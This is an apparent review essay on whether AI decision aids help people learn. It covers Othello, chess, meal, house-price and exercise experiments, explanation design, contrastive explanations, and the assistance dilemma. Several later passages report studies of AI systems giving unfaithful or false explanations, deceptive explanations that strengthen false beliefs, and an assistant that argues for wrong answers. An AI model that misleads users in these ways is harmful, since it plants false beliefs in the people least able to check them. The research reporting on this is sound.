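The table shows how the share of each kind of message in a player's conversation correlated with the player's Othello scores. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

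| Kind of message | Score with the assistant | Score afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the answer | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Asking for the answer was associated with better play while the assistant was available and worse play afterwards. Both correlations with unaided play are statistically significant, but even the larger one accounts for only about 13% of the variation in players' rankings.

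In Connect Four, players who made at least two of the three best moves unaided had thought aloud more often than the rest. They also asked for answers, but they included some of their own reasoning in 8.6% of their requests, compared with 1.4% among the weaker players.

The Othello study also had 100 players who never used the assistant. Players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages held 1.78 more discs per unaided game than this group. Players who mostly asked for answers did not differ clearly from the group, so the study gives little evidence that asking left them worse off than playing without the assistant.

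Two of the conversations illustrate the difference. One player typed "Where?!" and then "now?" four times, and finished the conversation in 68 seconds. This player won the assisted game with 33 of the 64 discs but averaged 24 alone. Another player gave a reason for each proposed move, and once assumed that the opponent could not take a corner. Because the player had stated this assumption, the assistant could correct it by pointing out that discs also capture along diagonals, which the player had not realised. This player averaged 36 discs alone, tied for the best result in the study.

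These are correlations, and Li and colleagues did not assign anyone to think aloud or to ask for answers. People who study the board closely probably have more to say about it, and they might learn just as much in silence. The association held after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each player's first move without help, confidence in that move and self-rated skill. But these measures barely predicted unaided play even among people who never had the assistant, so the adjustment does little to rule out differences in ability and even less to rule out differences in motivation.

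Players who thought aloud also received more hints and questions from the assistant, while players who asked for a move usually got one. Any benefit of thinking aloud could therefore come from the players' own reasoning, the better coaching it drew out, or both. Li and colleagues tested whether players' messages affected the replies by rewriting them and feeding them back to the assistant. Turning a message into a request for the next move made a direct answer more likely. Nobody played a game afterwards, so the experiment did not test whether the changed replies affected players.

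Thinking aloud is also broader than self-explanation. It included messages such as "Is a7 good? That's my initial thought", which name a move without a reason, and these messages were especially likely to get a direct answer. Nudging players to type more thoughts might produce many such messages and little reasoning. Li and colleagues propose a randomised experiment on thinking aloud, with a test puzzle beforehand to measure each player's skill. One group could be required to give a move and a reason before the assistant replies, much as Chi and colleagues went from counting students' explanations to prompting them.

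## Explanations given without a recommendation

A decision aid can show an explanation and leave out the recommendation. Someone who reads only "Avocados are a significant source of fat" still has to find the avocado in one of the two pictures and decide whether it settles the question. Gajos and Mamykina tested whether people learn when they have to reach the answer themselves.

The idea came from research on navigation. In a 2018 experiment by Sanorita Dey and colleagues, people navigated with a map that showed their position, and some of the maps also had arrows for each turn. The arrows did not improve navigation, and people without them learned significantly more about their surroundings.

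### The meal experiments

Each participant answered 24 questions about which of two meals had more carbohydrates, fat, protein or fibre. The questions came in sets of three, one for each phase of the test, and all three depended on the same fact, such as that soy beans contain more protein than most other beans. Participants received help only on the second question in each set. The order within each set was random for each participant, because better scores on an easier final question could otherwise have been mistaken for learning.

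Everyone received three forms of help, each on different facts. Two of them involved no AI:

- **Correctness feedback.** After answering, the person saw "Correct" or "Not quite". In earlier research this had taught people no more than giving no feedback at all.
- **Feedback with explanation.** After answering, the person also saw a one-line explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong. Earlier research had shown that people learn from this, so it set a high bar for the AI.

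The third form was advice from a simulated AI, the "Meal Assistant", and it changed from one experiment to the next. The instructions described the assistant as usually but not always right, although it never made a mistake. Participants got no feedback on the answers they gave with its help, because people who make real decisions with an AI seldom get immediate feedback.

The table shows the average learning gains as normalized change, so 0.342 means that people gained about a third of the knowledge they were missing.

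| Experiment | What the AI showed | With the AI | Correctness feedback | Feedback with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (251 people) | Recommendation and explanation | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| 2 (268 people) | The same, after the person had answered | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| 3 (221 people) | Explanation alone | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

In the first experiment, people learned no more from explained recommendations than from correctness feedback, but they learned significantly more from the same explanations when these came as feedback (p = 0.018). People could therefore understand the explanations, which contained something they did not know. The failure probably lay in how people used the explanations once the program had indicated the answer.

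Gajos and Mamykina expected the second design to work because answering first had reduced overreliance in earlier research. People in this condition read the explanation just after committing to an answer, as did people who got it as feedback, but they learned about a third as much. The researchers suggest that people may take feedback on a test more seriously than a program's suggestion, or that people in the second design accepted or rejected the suggested answer without combining the explanation with what they already knew. People who got feedback also knew when they had been wrong, whereas people who disagreed with the assistant couldn't be sure, because the assistant could be wrong.

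People learned significantly more from the explanation alone than from correctness feedback (p = 0.0007), and about as much as from feedback with an explanation. Their scores also rose more from the first questions to the assisted ones, with a normalized change of 0.422, compared with 0.158 and 0.144 in the two conditions without AI. In the first two experiments, the corresponding changes with the AI were 0.341 and 0.391. Leaving out the recommendation therefore does not seem to have reduced accuracy on this task.

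The researchers repeated the third experiment on a new sample, and every significant difference held, with effects of similar size. The paper gives the size of that sample as 270 in the results but 300 in the introduction.

None of the experiments directly compared an explanation alone with an explained recommendation. The 0.342 and the 0.206 come from different groups. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid online workers. The replication reduces this worry because it used only volunteers. The gains without AI were also similar across the three experiments.

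A recommendation does not always prevent learning. Gajos and Mamykina cite a 2020 experiment in which Devleena Das and Sonia Chernova found that people could learn from recommended chess moves when the explanations contained relevant knowledge of the game. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that chess players tend to think hard about their moves anyway. If so, withholding the answer matters most for people who would otherwise accept it without much thought.

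### How far the result reaches

People high in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone. In the third experiment and its replication combined, the 207 high scorers had a learning gain of 0.388 from explanations alone, and the 229 low scorers had a gain of 0.255 (p = 0.02). The two groups did not differ significantly with either form of feedback, so the high scorers were not simply better learners. Gajos and Mamykina worry that giving explanations without recommendations could create disparities. But in a later experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, low scorers learned more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, so explanations alone may still be the better choice for them.

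The assistant was always right. This strengthens the results of the first two experiments, since people failed to learn even from correct advice, but it is a serious limitation of the third. Someone who has to work out an answer from a wrong or irrelevant explanation could learn something false, even if the recommendation is hidden. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, wrong AI input led people to wrong answers whether it came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text.

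The test also came soon after the help, since paid participants typically finished the whole study in about six minutes. The results therefore show what people could use a few minutes later, but not whether they remembered it for longer. They also show only near transfer, because the last question applied the same fact to a new pair of meals. The participants had nothing at stake and no special knowledge of nutrition. A dietitian with a patient might read an explained recommendation much more carefully than they did.

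In the third design, green arrows pointed to the explanation, which appeared alone. In the other two AI designs they pointed to the recommended meal, so people may have read the explanation in the third design partly because it was easier to notice. Gajos and Mamykina reply that people learned reliably from explanations given as feedback, which had no arrows. The arrows are therefore unlikely to account for the whole effect. An experiment with the same arrows in both designs would show how much they contributed.

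### Naming the move or flagging the moment

An AI can leave out both the recommendation and the explanation and show only where to think. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe their experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. The players played full games, some with an "action signal" that revealed the best move at certain critical moments, some with an "attention signal" that marked the same moments as important without suggesting a move, and some with no help.

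At the critical moment, action signals improved play more than attention signals did. On later moves, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide after an action signal, but played better after an attention signal. Poulidis and colleagues call the pattern after action signals the "uncharted waters" effect and attribute it to reduced effort. One participant admitted becoming lazy and trusting the signals "without calculating". Over the whole game, players with either signal still did better than players with none.

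Reduced effort may not be the only cause. A player who follows a revealed move may not understand the plan behind the resulting position. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) starts from the observation that people often depart from the best line of play, so a strong program's top-ranked move can be poor help for someone who cannot follow it up. In its experiment, with 20 players and 600 games, help that took account of how people actually play improved the results of weak and intermediate players and did as well as expert help for strong players. On this account, the players in the larger experiment may have been thinking as hard as before, but in positions that were harder for them.

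The later moves were in the same game, so the experiment measured how help at one moment carried over to the next few decisions, not whether players were stronger the following week. An attention signal also gives more help than it seems to, because players normally have to notice for themselves that a position is critical. A player who always receives the warning may have less practice in noticing.

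Strong players gained the most from attention signals, which gave them over 70% of the benefit of seeing the move itself. A warning to look closely is of limited use to someone who does not know what to look for, as research on worked examples would predict.

### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a more thorough change, in which the AI responds to the user's ideas. Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and never gives an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would rather have, three chose Bluster. This is weak evidence about what people would use, because participants in the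 cognitive-forcing experiment tended to rate the designs that required more thought as more complex.

Miller calls the second approach evaluative AI. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could belong to any of seven categories. The system highlights three as plausible, without ranking them. The doctor picks one to explore, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The system then lists the evidence for it (the lesion is on the back, its colour fits, there is scarring and it sometimes bleeds) and against it (the lesion is asymmetric, it itches and its colour changed recently). The doctor can explore the other two in the same way before deciding.

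The argument for this design is based on research, cited by Miller, that experts first use intuition to narrow the options and then test each one. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that he also cites, those who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. An explained recommendation doesn't help much with this way of deciding, because it argues for a single option that the person may not have been considering.

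Miller argues that cognitive forcing does not solve this problem because the system still gives reasons only for its own choice. He compares it to Bluster pausing before giving an opinion. The same objection applies to the explanation shown alone in the meal experiment, since "Avocados are a significant source of fat" supports only the salad. This restriction matters in a choice among seven diagnoses, though it hardly matters between two meals.

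Evaluative AI looks promising for learning because users have to commit to an idea, and evidence against a mistaken idea gives them a chance to correct it. Miller, however, aimed to improve decisions. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence on several options will probably take more effort than reading about one.

### Two experiments on evidence for and against

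Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, had 302 people judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. The AI was wrong about half of the houses. Its evidence consisted of weights, one for each of six features of the house:

weight of evidence = log( P(feature | hypothesis) / P(feature | any other hypothesis) )

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In an invented example, 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace and 20% of other houses do. For the hypothesis "high", a fireplace has a weight of log 3, or about +1.10. If 10% of high-priced houses and 40% of the others are very old, being very old has a weight of log 0.25, or about −1.39. The system adds the weights, which assumes that the features are independent. A very old house with a fireplace has a total weight of −0.29, which lowers the chance of a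 high price from about 33% to 27%.

One group saw the AI's prediction and the weights for it. A second saw the same weights without the prediction, and a third saw the weights for all three prices without a prediction. The researchers counted how often people's answers matched the AI's. They also calculated a Brier score, which penalises confident wrong answers. Lower scores are better.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence alone | Evidence on all three prices |
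|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Same answer as the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Different answer when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

The third group made the best judgements, by a modest but significant margin, and took no longer than the others. Because every group had AI, the table cannot show how many of the matching wrong answers the AI caused.

The design in the second column corresponds to the one that worked for meals, but it did badly here. According to written comments from a further 95 people, those who saw only the evidence for a hidden prediction often ignored that evidence and relied on the features of the house. They could see that the location strongly favoured some price, but not which one. Le and colleagues think this explains why their result differs from that of Gajos and Mamykina, whose explanations pointed plainly to one of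 the two meals.

Showing people evidence on every option can also mislead them. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the true price was high.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from showing people evidence for and against a conclusion without a recommendation. The 375 participants used 20 facts, such as age and education, to estimate how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income, for a bonus of up to £6. One group could click on two buttons to see the evidence for and against. This group had the worst average Brier score of the five groups, 0.230 (lower is better), compared with 0.200 for people with no AI and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation. The differences between the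 groups were not significant (p = 0.154), so the experiment does not establish that the design did harm. People in the evaluative group took about ten seconds longer per estimate than people with no AI, and 63% of them opened all the evidence.

The task gave evaluative AI little opportunity to help. The AI's score on these people was 0.178, not much better than that of participants working alone. With only two possible answers, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so there were no competing hypotheses to explore. Kornowicz also asked participants how they had made their estimates. Of those without AI, 92% mentioned at least one fact about the people they had assessed, compared with 55% of the evaluative group. The evaluative group could also talk about the AI, but the gap is consistent with evidence replacing some of participants' own analysis.

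Neither experiment tested participants afterwards without the AI, so they provide no direct evidence about learning. Evaluative AI is a reasonable way to try to get people to reason, but the results for decisions are mixed.

Experts in a high-stakes setting may use such information differently. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 25 doctors to think aloud about complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One interface showed the predicted risk that the patient would need a second drug under whichever treatment plan the doctor selected. Some pieces of information helped the doctors resolve contradictions, and others prompted them to consider alternatives. The doctors valued information that added to what they already knew and was relevant to the decision they were making. The study examined how they reasoned during a case and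 did not measure whether they learned anything for the next one.

### When the answer is hard to withhold

Sometimes people have no time to reach a decision from explanations alone. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a pilot who needs an instruction to change course to avoid a collision. Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers.

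In other cases the explanation makes the recommendation obvious. If a bank's program hides its recommendation but displays "The applicant has missed several payments", a loan officer can easily guess it. With the chart of eight weights, the officer has to add up the numbers to find the recommendation, which teaches nothing about lending. In the meal task, people had to apply a fact about food to the food in front of them, and the design probably depends on leaving out that kind of step.

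Choosing what to explain is hard when there are many options. With two meals, a reason for one is also a reason against the other. Gajos and Mamykina point out that a doctor choosing among many treatments may be comparing any two of them, so the system would have to predict which two before it could offer a useful reason.

Hiding a recommendation also lowers accuracy when the AI is much better than its user. In the house-price experiment, people who saw only the evidence for the hidden prediction disagreed with the AI in 41% of the cases where it was right, compared with 18% for people who saw the prediction. If those rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the first group would agree with its correct answer in 53% of all cases and the second in 74%.

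## What the explanation says

The fourth premise is that the explanation is true and addresses what the user gets wrong. A person can read an explanation, think about it and reason from it, and still learn little because it contains nothing they were missing. If the explanation is false, they may learn something false.

### Explaining the model or the subject

"Avocados are a significant source of fat" is a fact about food and doesn't depend on how a program processed the picture of the salad. Many AI systems instead explain how they reached their output. For a photograph, they often highlight the part of the image that most influenced the result. For a table of data, they often list weights, like the eight numbers in the loan chart.

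Suppose the meal program marked the salad and, instead of showing the line about avocados, shaded a green patch in the picture. A user who knows that avocados are fatty can recognise the avocado and see the point. But a user who thinks all vegetables are lean can see only that something green influenced the program, because nothing on the screen identifies the food or connects it with fat. The shading can accurately show what influenced the program without teaching this user that avocados are fatty, which they will need to know at the buffet.

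People can learn more about the subject from weights, but only as far as the model is accurate. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 42 professionals learned to predict bike rentals from plots of how much each feature contributed to a model's prediction. The researchers had trained the model on reduced data and deliberately included cases that it predicted poorly, where it diverged from a model trained on all the data. A participant who learned the plots perfectly would repeat the model's mistakes on those cases.

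People can learn how a model behaves without learning much about its subject. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. The participants then predicted which of two new posts the same algorithm would rank higher. They did best when the algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would have. If any of these conditions failed, their predictions were close to guesses. People therefore mostly learned to predict algorithms that used concepts they already had. Being able to predict a system helps people decide when to rely on it, but adds little to what they can do alone.

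An explanation can also be right about the subject but wrong about how the model reached its output. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes that process accurately. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues call plausible but unfaithful reasons "bogus explanations". An auditor who wants to know whether a bank's program discriminates needs faithful explanations. Someone learning about nutrition can benefit from the avocado explanation as long as it is true, even if the program chose the salad for some other reason.

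The information also has to be new to the reader. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI helped people to classify texts. When people judged whether a text was deceptive, all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative in tone, the explanations added little, because they contained little information that people lacked. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations to find out what information they lack, and then choosing explanations that provide it.

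### Fact and foil

The information a person is missing often depends on which alternative they have in mind. When someone asked Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he is said to have answered, "because that's where the money is." Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, use the story to show that one question can call for different answers. The questioner wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

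A contrastive explanation gives the reasons why one answer is better than a particular alternative. The philosopher Peter Lipton called the actual event or choice the fact and the alternative the foil. If a program recommends medication A to a doctor who was about to prescribe medication B, B is the foil. A list of A's merits may leave the doctor wondering what is wrong with B. With a contrastive explanation, the doctor would learn that B works faster but A is less likely to interact with the patient's other drugs.

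Contrastive explanations are easy to confuse with counterfactual ones, which describe how a different input would have changed the output. "With a smaller loan, the program would have approved this applicant" is counterfactual because it compares two applications, whereas the sentence about the drugs compares two treatments for the same patient. The distinction is less clear when a program has only two possible outputs.

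People rarely state the foil, so the explainer has to infer it. Besch and Gerstenberg had 200 people read 15 short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window. One group chose which alternative a person had in mind when asking why the event happened. Other groups judged what might happen next, what was most similar to the event, or what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the first group's choices (r = 0.82, against 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for what might happen next).

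Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. A Llama model matched people's most common choice in 12 of the 15 scenes, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two small models in 5 and 6. Newer models may do better. A decision aid has less information than these models did, since its user usually hasn't asked a question.

Contrastive explanations are also shorter, because they leave out whatever the two options share. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) confirms this for software that acts on explicitly stored beliefs and goals. But shorter explanations do not guarantee better understanding. The same paper cites an experiment on automated driving by Omeiza and colleagues, in which people given contrastive explanations understood no better than people given ordinary "why" explanations. The contrastive group was better only at deciding who was accountable for a collision or a near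 miss.

### Predicting what people get wrong

Buçinca and colleagues argue that the foil should be the answer a person would probably have given. Other methods usually use the model's second choice, which may be an option no user would consider. On simulated cases, the two approaches chose the same foil only about 63% of the time.

Their method has four parts, which they built for the task of choosing one of seven exercises for a fictitious person. The first is an expert scoring model. It compares the person and the exercise on intensity (too hard or too easy), on three goals (cardiovascular fitness, muscle and flexibility) and on two preferences (indoors or outdoors, alone or in a group). Each of these seven comparisons gives a number g, which the model multiplies by a weight w:

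score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₇g₇

The model recommends the exercise with the highest score. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced 322 judgements from a kinesiology expert, each ranking one exercise above another for a particular person. For people left out of the fitting, the model's rankings matched the expert's in 86% of comparisons.

The second part is a model of likely human answers. It uses the same formula, but the researchers fitted its weights to the choices of 20 people with no special training. It matched people's choices in only 69% of the comparisons left out of the fitting, because those choices varied a great deal. The foil is the exercise this model ranks highest, or the second highest if the AI recommends the first.

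The third part subtracts one option from the other, aspect by aspect, using the expert's weights:

difference on aspect i = wᵢ × (gᵢ for the recommendation − gᵢ for the foil)

One of the paper's characters is Natalie, who is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates, and the human model predicts that many people would choose resistance training. The numbers in the table are invented, but they lead to the explanation participants saw.

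| Aspect | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muscle building | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Flexibility | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Indoors | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| In a group | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **+6** | **+4** | **+2** |

A positive difference favours pilates and a negative one favours resistance training. The method drops any aspect with a difference of zero, and here it keeps only muscle building and flexibility.

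In the fourth part, a language model (GPT-4) turns these differences into prose. The researchers gave it the two exercises, the aspects on which each was better, and a template. They let it add only small pieces of common knowledge, such as that pilates stretches the muscles. Natalie's explanation was that although resistance training may build more muscle, pilates does more for flexibility, which she also wants. One of the researchers checked all the explanations and found no major errors, only an occasional mix-up of indoor and outdoor preferences.

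The ordinary explanation for Natalie had three points: pilates suits her fitness level, serves both her goals and fits her preferences. All three are reasonable, but only part of the second is relevant to the mistake of choosing resistance training, which overlooks her wish to be more flexible. A reader would have to find that part in the list.

### The exercise experiment

Each of the 628 participants chose exercises for five characters alone, then for 14 with whatever help their group received, then for five more alone. The AI was right about 10 of the 14, or 71.4%. One group had no AI and one had ordinary explained recommendations. The other three had contrastive explanations with different foils:

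- the predicted human answer, labelled as what many people would choose
- a random exercise, with the same label
- the participant's own answer, which they gave before seeing the AI's

The table shows the proportion of correct answers in the last phase, adjusted for scores in the first. The advantages are in standard deviations, with p-values corrected for multiple comparisons.

| Help in the middle phase | Unaided score afterwards | Advantage over no AI | Advantage over ordinary explanations |
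|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast with predicted answer | 0.47 | 0.65 (p < 0.001) | 0.35 (p = 0.02) |
| Contrast with own first answer | 0.43 | 0.47 (p = 0.006) | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Contrast with random exercise | 0.41 | 0.40 (p = 0.02) | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 0.39 | 0.30 (not significant) | – |
| No AI | 0.32 | – | – |

People who saw the recommendation contrasted with a predicted answer learned significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations. The difference of 0.08 is less than half a question on a five-question test, but it came from one short session, and the two groups were about equally accurate while using the AI (0.56 against 0.58). The result is evidence that people can learn from an AI that gives them the answer, if the explanation has the right content.

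Comparisons with the group that had no AI are less reliable than comparisons among the AI groups. The researchers excluded people in the AI groups who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but they describe no such rule for people working alone. The exclusions could therefore have removed weak participants from the AI groups only.

The experiment provides weaker evidence on why the contrast helped. If the contrast worked by addressing people's mistakes, a predicted foil should clearly beat a random one, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise was often a sensible choice, since most exercises meet at least some of a person's goals. A random foil would probably do worse if the choices were medical treatments, since most would be absurd for any given patient.

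Explanations that used a person's own answer as the foil were not significantly better than ordinary ones, even though that should be the best foil. Participants who saw these explanations did improve. Their initial answers, given before they saw the AI's, moved up the expert's ranking over the 14 decisions (r = −0.15 between trial number and rank, where a lower rank is better), while the answers of people without AI did not. But the group that saw their own answers as foils received fewer contrasts than the other two groups, because they saw an ordinary explanation whenever their answer matched the AI's.

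Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. People followed wrong recommendations 58% of the time with a predicted foil, 58% with ordinary explanations, 54% with a random foil and 59% when they answered first. Part of the reason is that when the AI was wrong, the researchers had chosen a predicted foil that was also wrong, so participants were comparing two bad options. Another is that naming a foil acted partly as a recommendation. People who rejected the AI's choice were more likely to pick the foil if the explanation had mentioned it, even when it was random.

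Answering first had reduced overreliance in the earlier meal experiment on cognitive forcing, but it did not here. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an argument against a person's own choice is more persuasive than a general argument for the AI's choice. If so, an explanation that targets the user's answer will be most convincing when the user is right and the AI is wrong.

Participants whose explanations used a predicted foil learned more than those given ordinary explanations but felt no more competent. Those who answered first learned about as much as the predicted-foil group but felt significantly less competent than either of the other groups. They also felt less free in their choices and less connected to the AI than the predicted-foil group did. Perhaps they took the explanations as criticism, since most of them saw one that argued against an answer they had just given.

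The researchers also measured actively open-minded thinking, the tendency to weigh new evidence against one's beliefs and consider other people's opinions. With a predicted foil, people high in it scored 0.52 afterwards and people low in it 0.42 (p = 0.01). With ordinary explanations, the scores were 0.40 and 0.38. Contrast therefore seems to have helped open-minded people most, perhaps because it gives them a second opinion to consider. Need for cognition made no significant difference (0.49 against 0.47 with a predicted foil).

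### Explaining a person's own error

Later experiments with language models do not clearly support tailoring an explanation to a person's mistake. Eleftheriou and colleagues tested a contrastive assistant that raised common misconceptions, but it had no significant advantage over a standard chatbot. Users saw about 2.5 of its questions per task and answered about 0.8, so many users may not have engaged with the contrast.

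Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, tested the idea more directly with 400 adults who could not yet turn a word problem into an equation. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard, and one side of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. One participant wrote x + 2y = 500, which leaves out the whole side instead of only the 10-foot gate.

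After each of three such problems, one group saw only the correct equation. A second group also got a general explanation of it with a diagram, and a third got the general explanation plus two or three sentences from a language model about their own error. A fourth group worked towards the answer with a chatbot that asked guiding questions and withheld the solution until late in the conversation.

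On harder versions of the practised problems, people who had read about their own errors did no better than people who had read only the general explanation. Neither group did reliably better than people who saw only the correct equation, although people who received explanations or tutoring rated the feedback as more helpful than the others did. With about 100 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

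The guided group scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two groups with explanations (p = 0.048), but its members spent nearly twice as long practising. They did no better on questions that went beyond what they had practised. They corrected 131 of their 206 errors during the conversations. Helping people correct a mistake may therefore be more useful than describing it to them, though the extra time could explain some of the difference.

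Asher and colleagues suggest that the sentences about a person's error were redundant alongside a general explanation, or gave people more to process. That would help to reconcile their result with the exercise experiment, where the contrast replaced the full list of reasons with a shorter text about the one or two aspects that mattered. In both experiments, explanations that responded to a person's actual answer had no significant advantage over general ones. A predicted foil may help less by matching the person's mistake than by limiting the explanation to the difference between two plausible options. An experiment could test this by giving some people the short text about flexibility without mentioning resistance training.

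### Wrong reasons for right answers

Buçinca and colleagues had the AI support even its wrong recommendations with true facts. Real systems may give false explanations, and language models in particular can give a correct answer and a false reason for it.

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how such reasons affect people's later performance without AI. The study had 160 people identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone first read a description of each style and classified six pictures alone, then classified 12 with or without AI help, then six new ones alone. The AI's answers were always right. One group saw only the answers, a second saw the answers with correct explanations, a third saw them with incorrect explanations, and a fourth had no AI. The incorrect explanations mentioned things visible in the picture but described the features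 of a different style.

The last row of the table shows how well people described the three styles at the end. A language model graded these descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human coders.

| | No AI | Answer only | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the help | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Unaided score afterwards | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
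| Description of the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

The unaided test does not establish the abstract's claim that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task. People who had seen incorrect explanations did about as well as people who had seen only answers, and they did not score significantly lower than people who had seen correct explanations (p = 0.085). Their scores rose by 11.2 percentage points from the first test to the last, compared with 13.7 for people with correct explanations and 13.8 for people with answers only.

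Spitzer and colleagues support the claim with the drop in scores after the AI was removed, but the size of that drop is a poor measure of damage to people's knowledge. People given incorrect explanations dropped by 22.7 points, more than twice as much as people who never had AI. However, people who had seen only correct answers dropped by 22.5 points. Anyone whose score depends on a reliable helper will score lower without it.

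There is somewhat better evidence that the false reasons affected how people explained the styles. People given false reasons described the styles significantly worse than people who had seen only the answers (p = 0.046), though not significantly worse than people who had correct explanations or no AI.

Participants plausibly learned to recognise the styles from the 12 correctly labelled pictures, regardless of the accompanying text. Someone can sort buildings by their general look and still have false beliefs about what makes one Georgian. Similarly, someone in the meal task could correctly pick the salad every time but believe that the lettuce makes it fatty. They would do well on similar salads and badly on a plain green one.

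The experiment probably understates the danger in two ways. Participants could reopen the correct descriptions of the styles while the AI was helping them, and few users of a decision aid have such easy access to a reliable reference. The AI also never gave a wrong answer, so participants always had correct labels to learn from, which users don't have when the answer and the reason are both wrong.

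### Errors that people notice and errors they miss

Some false explanations are easier for students to detect than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams. In a question about owners of dogs and cats, the feedback mentioned birds and fish, which a student would easily notice. Eight other pieces of feedback treated an ordinal variable as if its categories had no order. A student who is still learning what an ordinal variable is cannot be expected to recognize the error. The paper warns that such convincing mistakes "silently" introduce wrong concepts, but it did not test what students learned from them.

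People seem to notice irrelevant reasons more easily than false ones. In the experiment behind *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), misleading AI explanations could strengthen people's belief in false information. Explanations were less credible when they had no logical bearing on the AI's verdict, but a tendency to reflect did not necessarily protect people. Many users would be suspicious if told that a salad is fattier "because it is served cold". But "because lettuce is rich in oil" would be a good reason if it were true, and only someone who knows about lettuce can reject it, so the people who most need an explanation are the least able to check it.

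Noticing an error does not always make people more wary either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes experiments with an assistant that argued for false answers. Without feedback, people resisted some of its false claims but did not become more sceptical of the assistant. The paper suggests that they were sure enough to keep their own answer but needed outside confirmation to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

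True explanations that correct a particular false belief may not build a general skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged whether items were true or false, with and without an AI, over four weeks. They were more accurate with the AI's help, but their accuracy on new items they judged alone later in the same session fell from week to week. Accuracy at the start of each session did not fall comparably, so tiredness or a temporary loss of effort is as likely an explanation as a lasting loss of skill. Either way, the conversations did not leave people better at judging new claims. Unlike a fact about avocados, which applies to every meal that contains them, a refutation of one false claim may contain little that applies to the next.

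Feedback on outcomes can expose a false explanation that sounds right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses 74 studies of people working with AI to find when the pair did better than either the person or the AI alone. Explanations were associated with better joint results when participants learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse results when they did not. The studies differed in many other ways, so feedback may not be the cause, and the reanalysis covers joint performance, not what people could do afterwards. Feedback on many decisions also comes late or never. A loan officer who rejects an applicant because of a false explanation will not find out whether that applicant would have repaid.

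## Help on demand

The fifth premise is that the user keeps reasoning when easier help is available. A person working out whether the avocado outweighs the mayonnaise can usually press a button or open a chatbot to get the answer. Designers of tutoring software have long argued about how readily a program should give answers.

### The assistance dilemma

When a student gets stuck, a tutor can explain the step, give a hint or say nothing. Helping saves time and may stop the student from giving up, but it can also take away work that would have taught them something. In 2007 Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who ran experiments with tutoring software, called the problem of balancing these effects the assistance dilemma. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* places it at the centre of the debate between educators who favour direct instruction and those who favour discovery. It argues that neither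 side is simply right, because the best amount of help depends on the goal and on what the student already knows.

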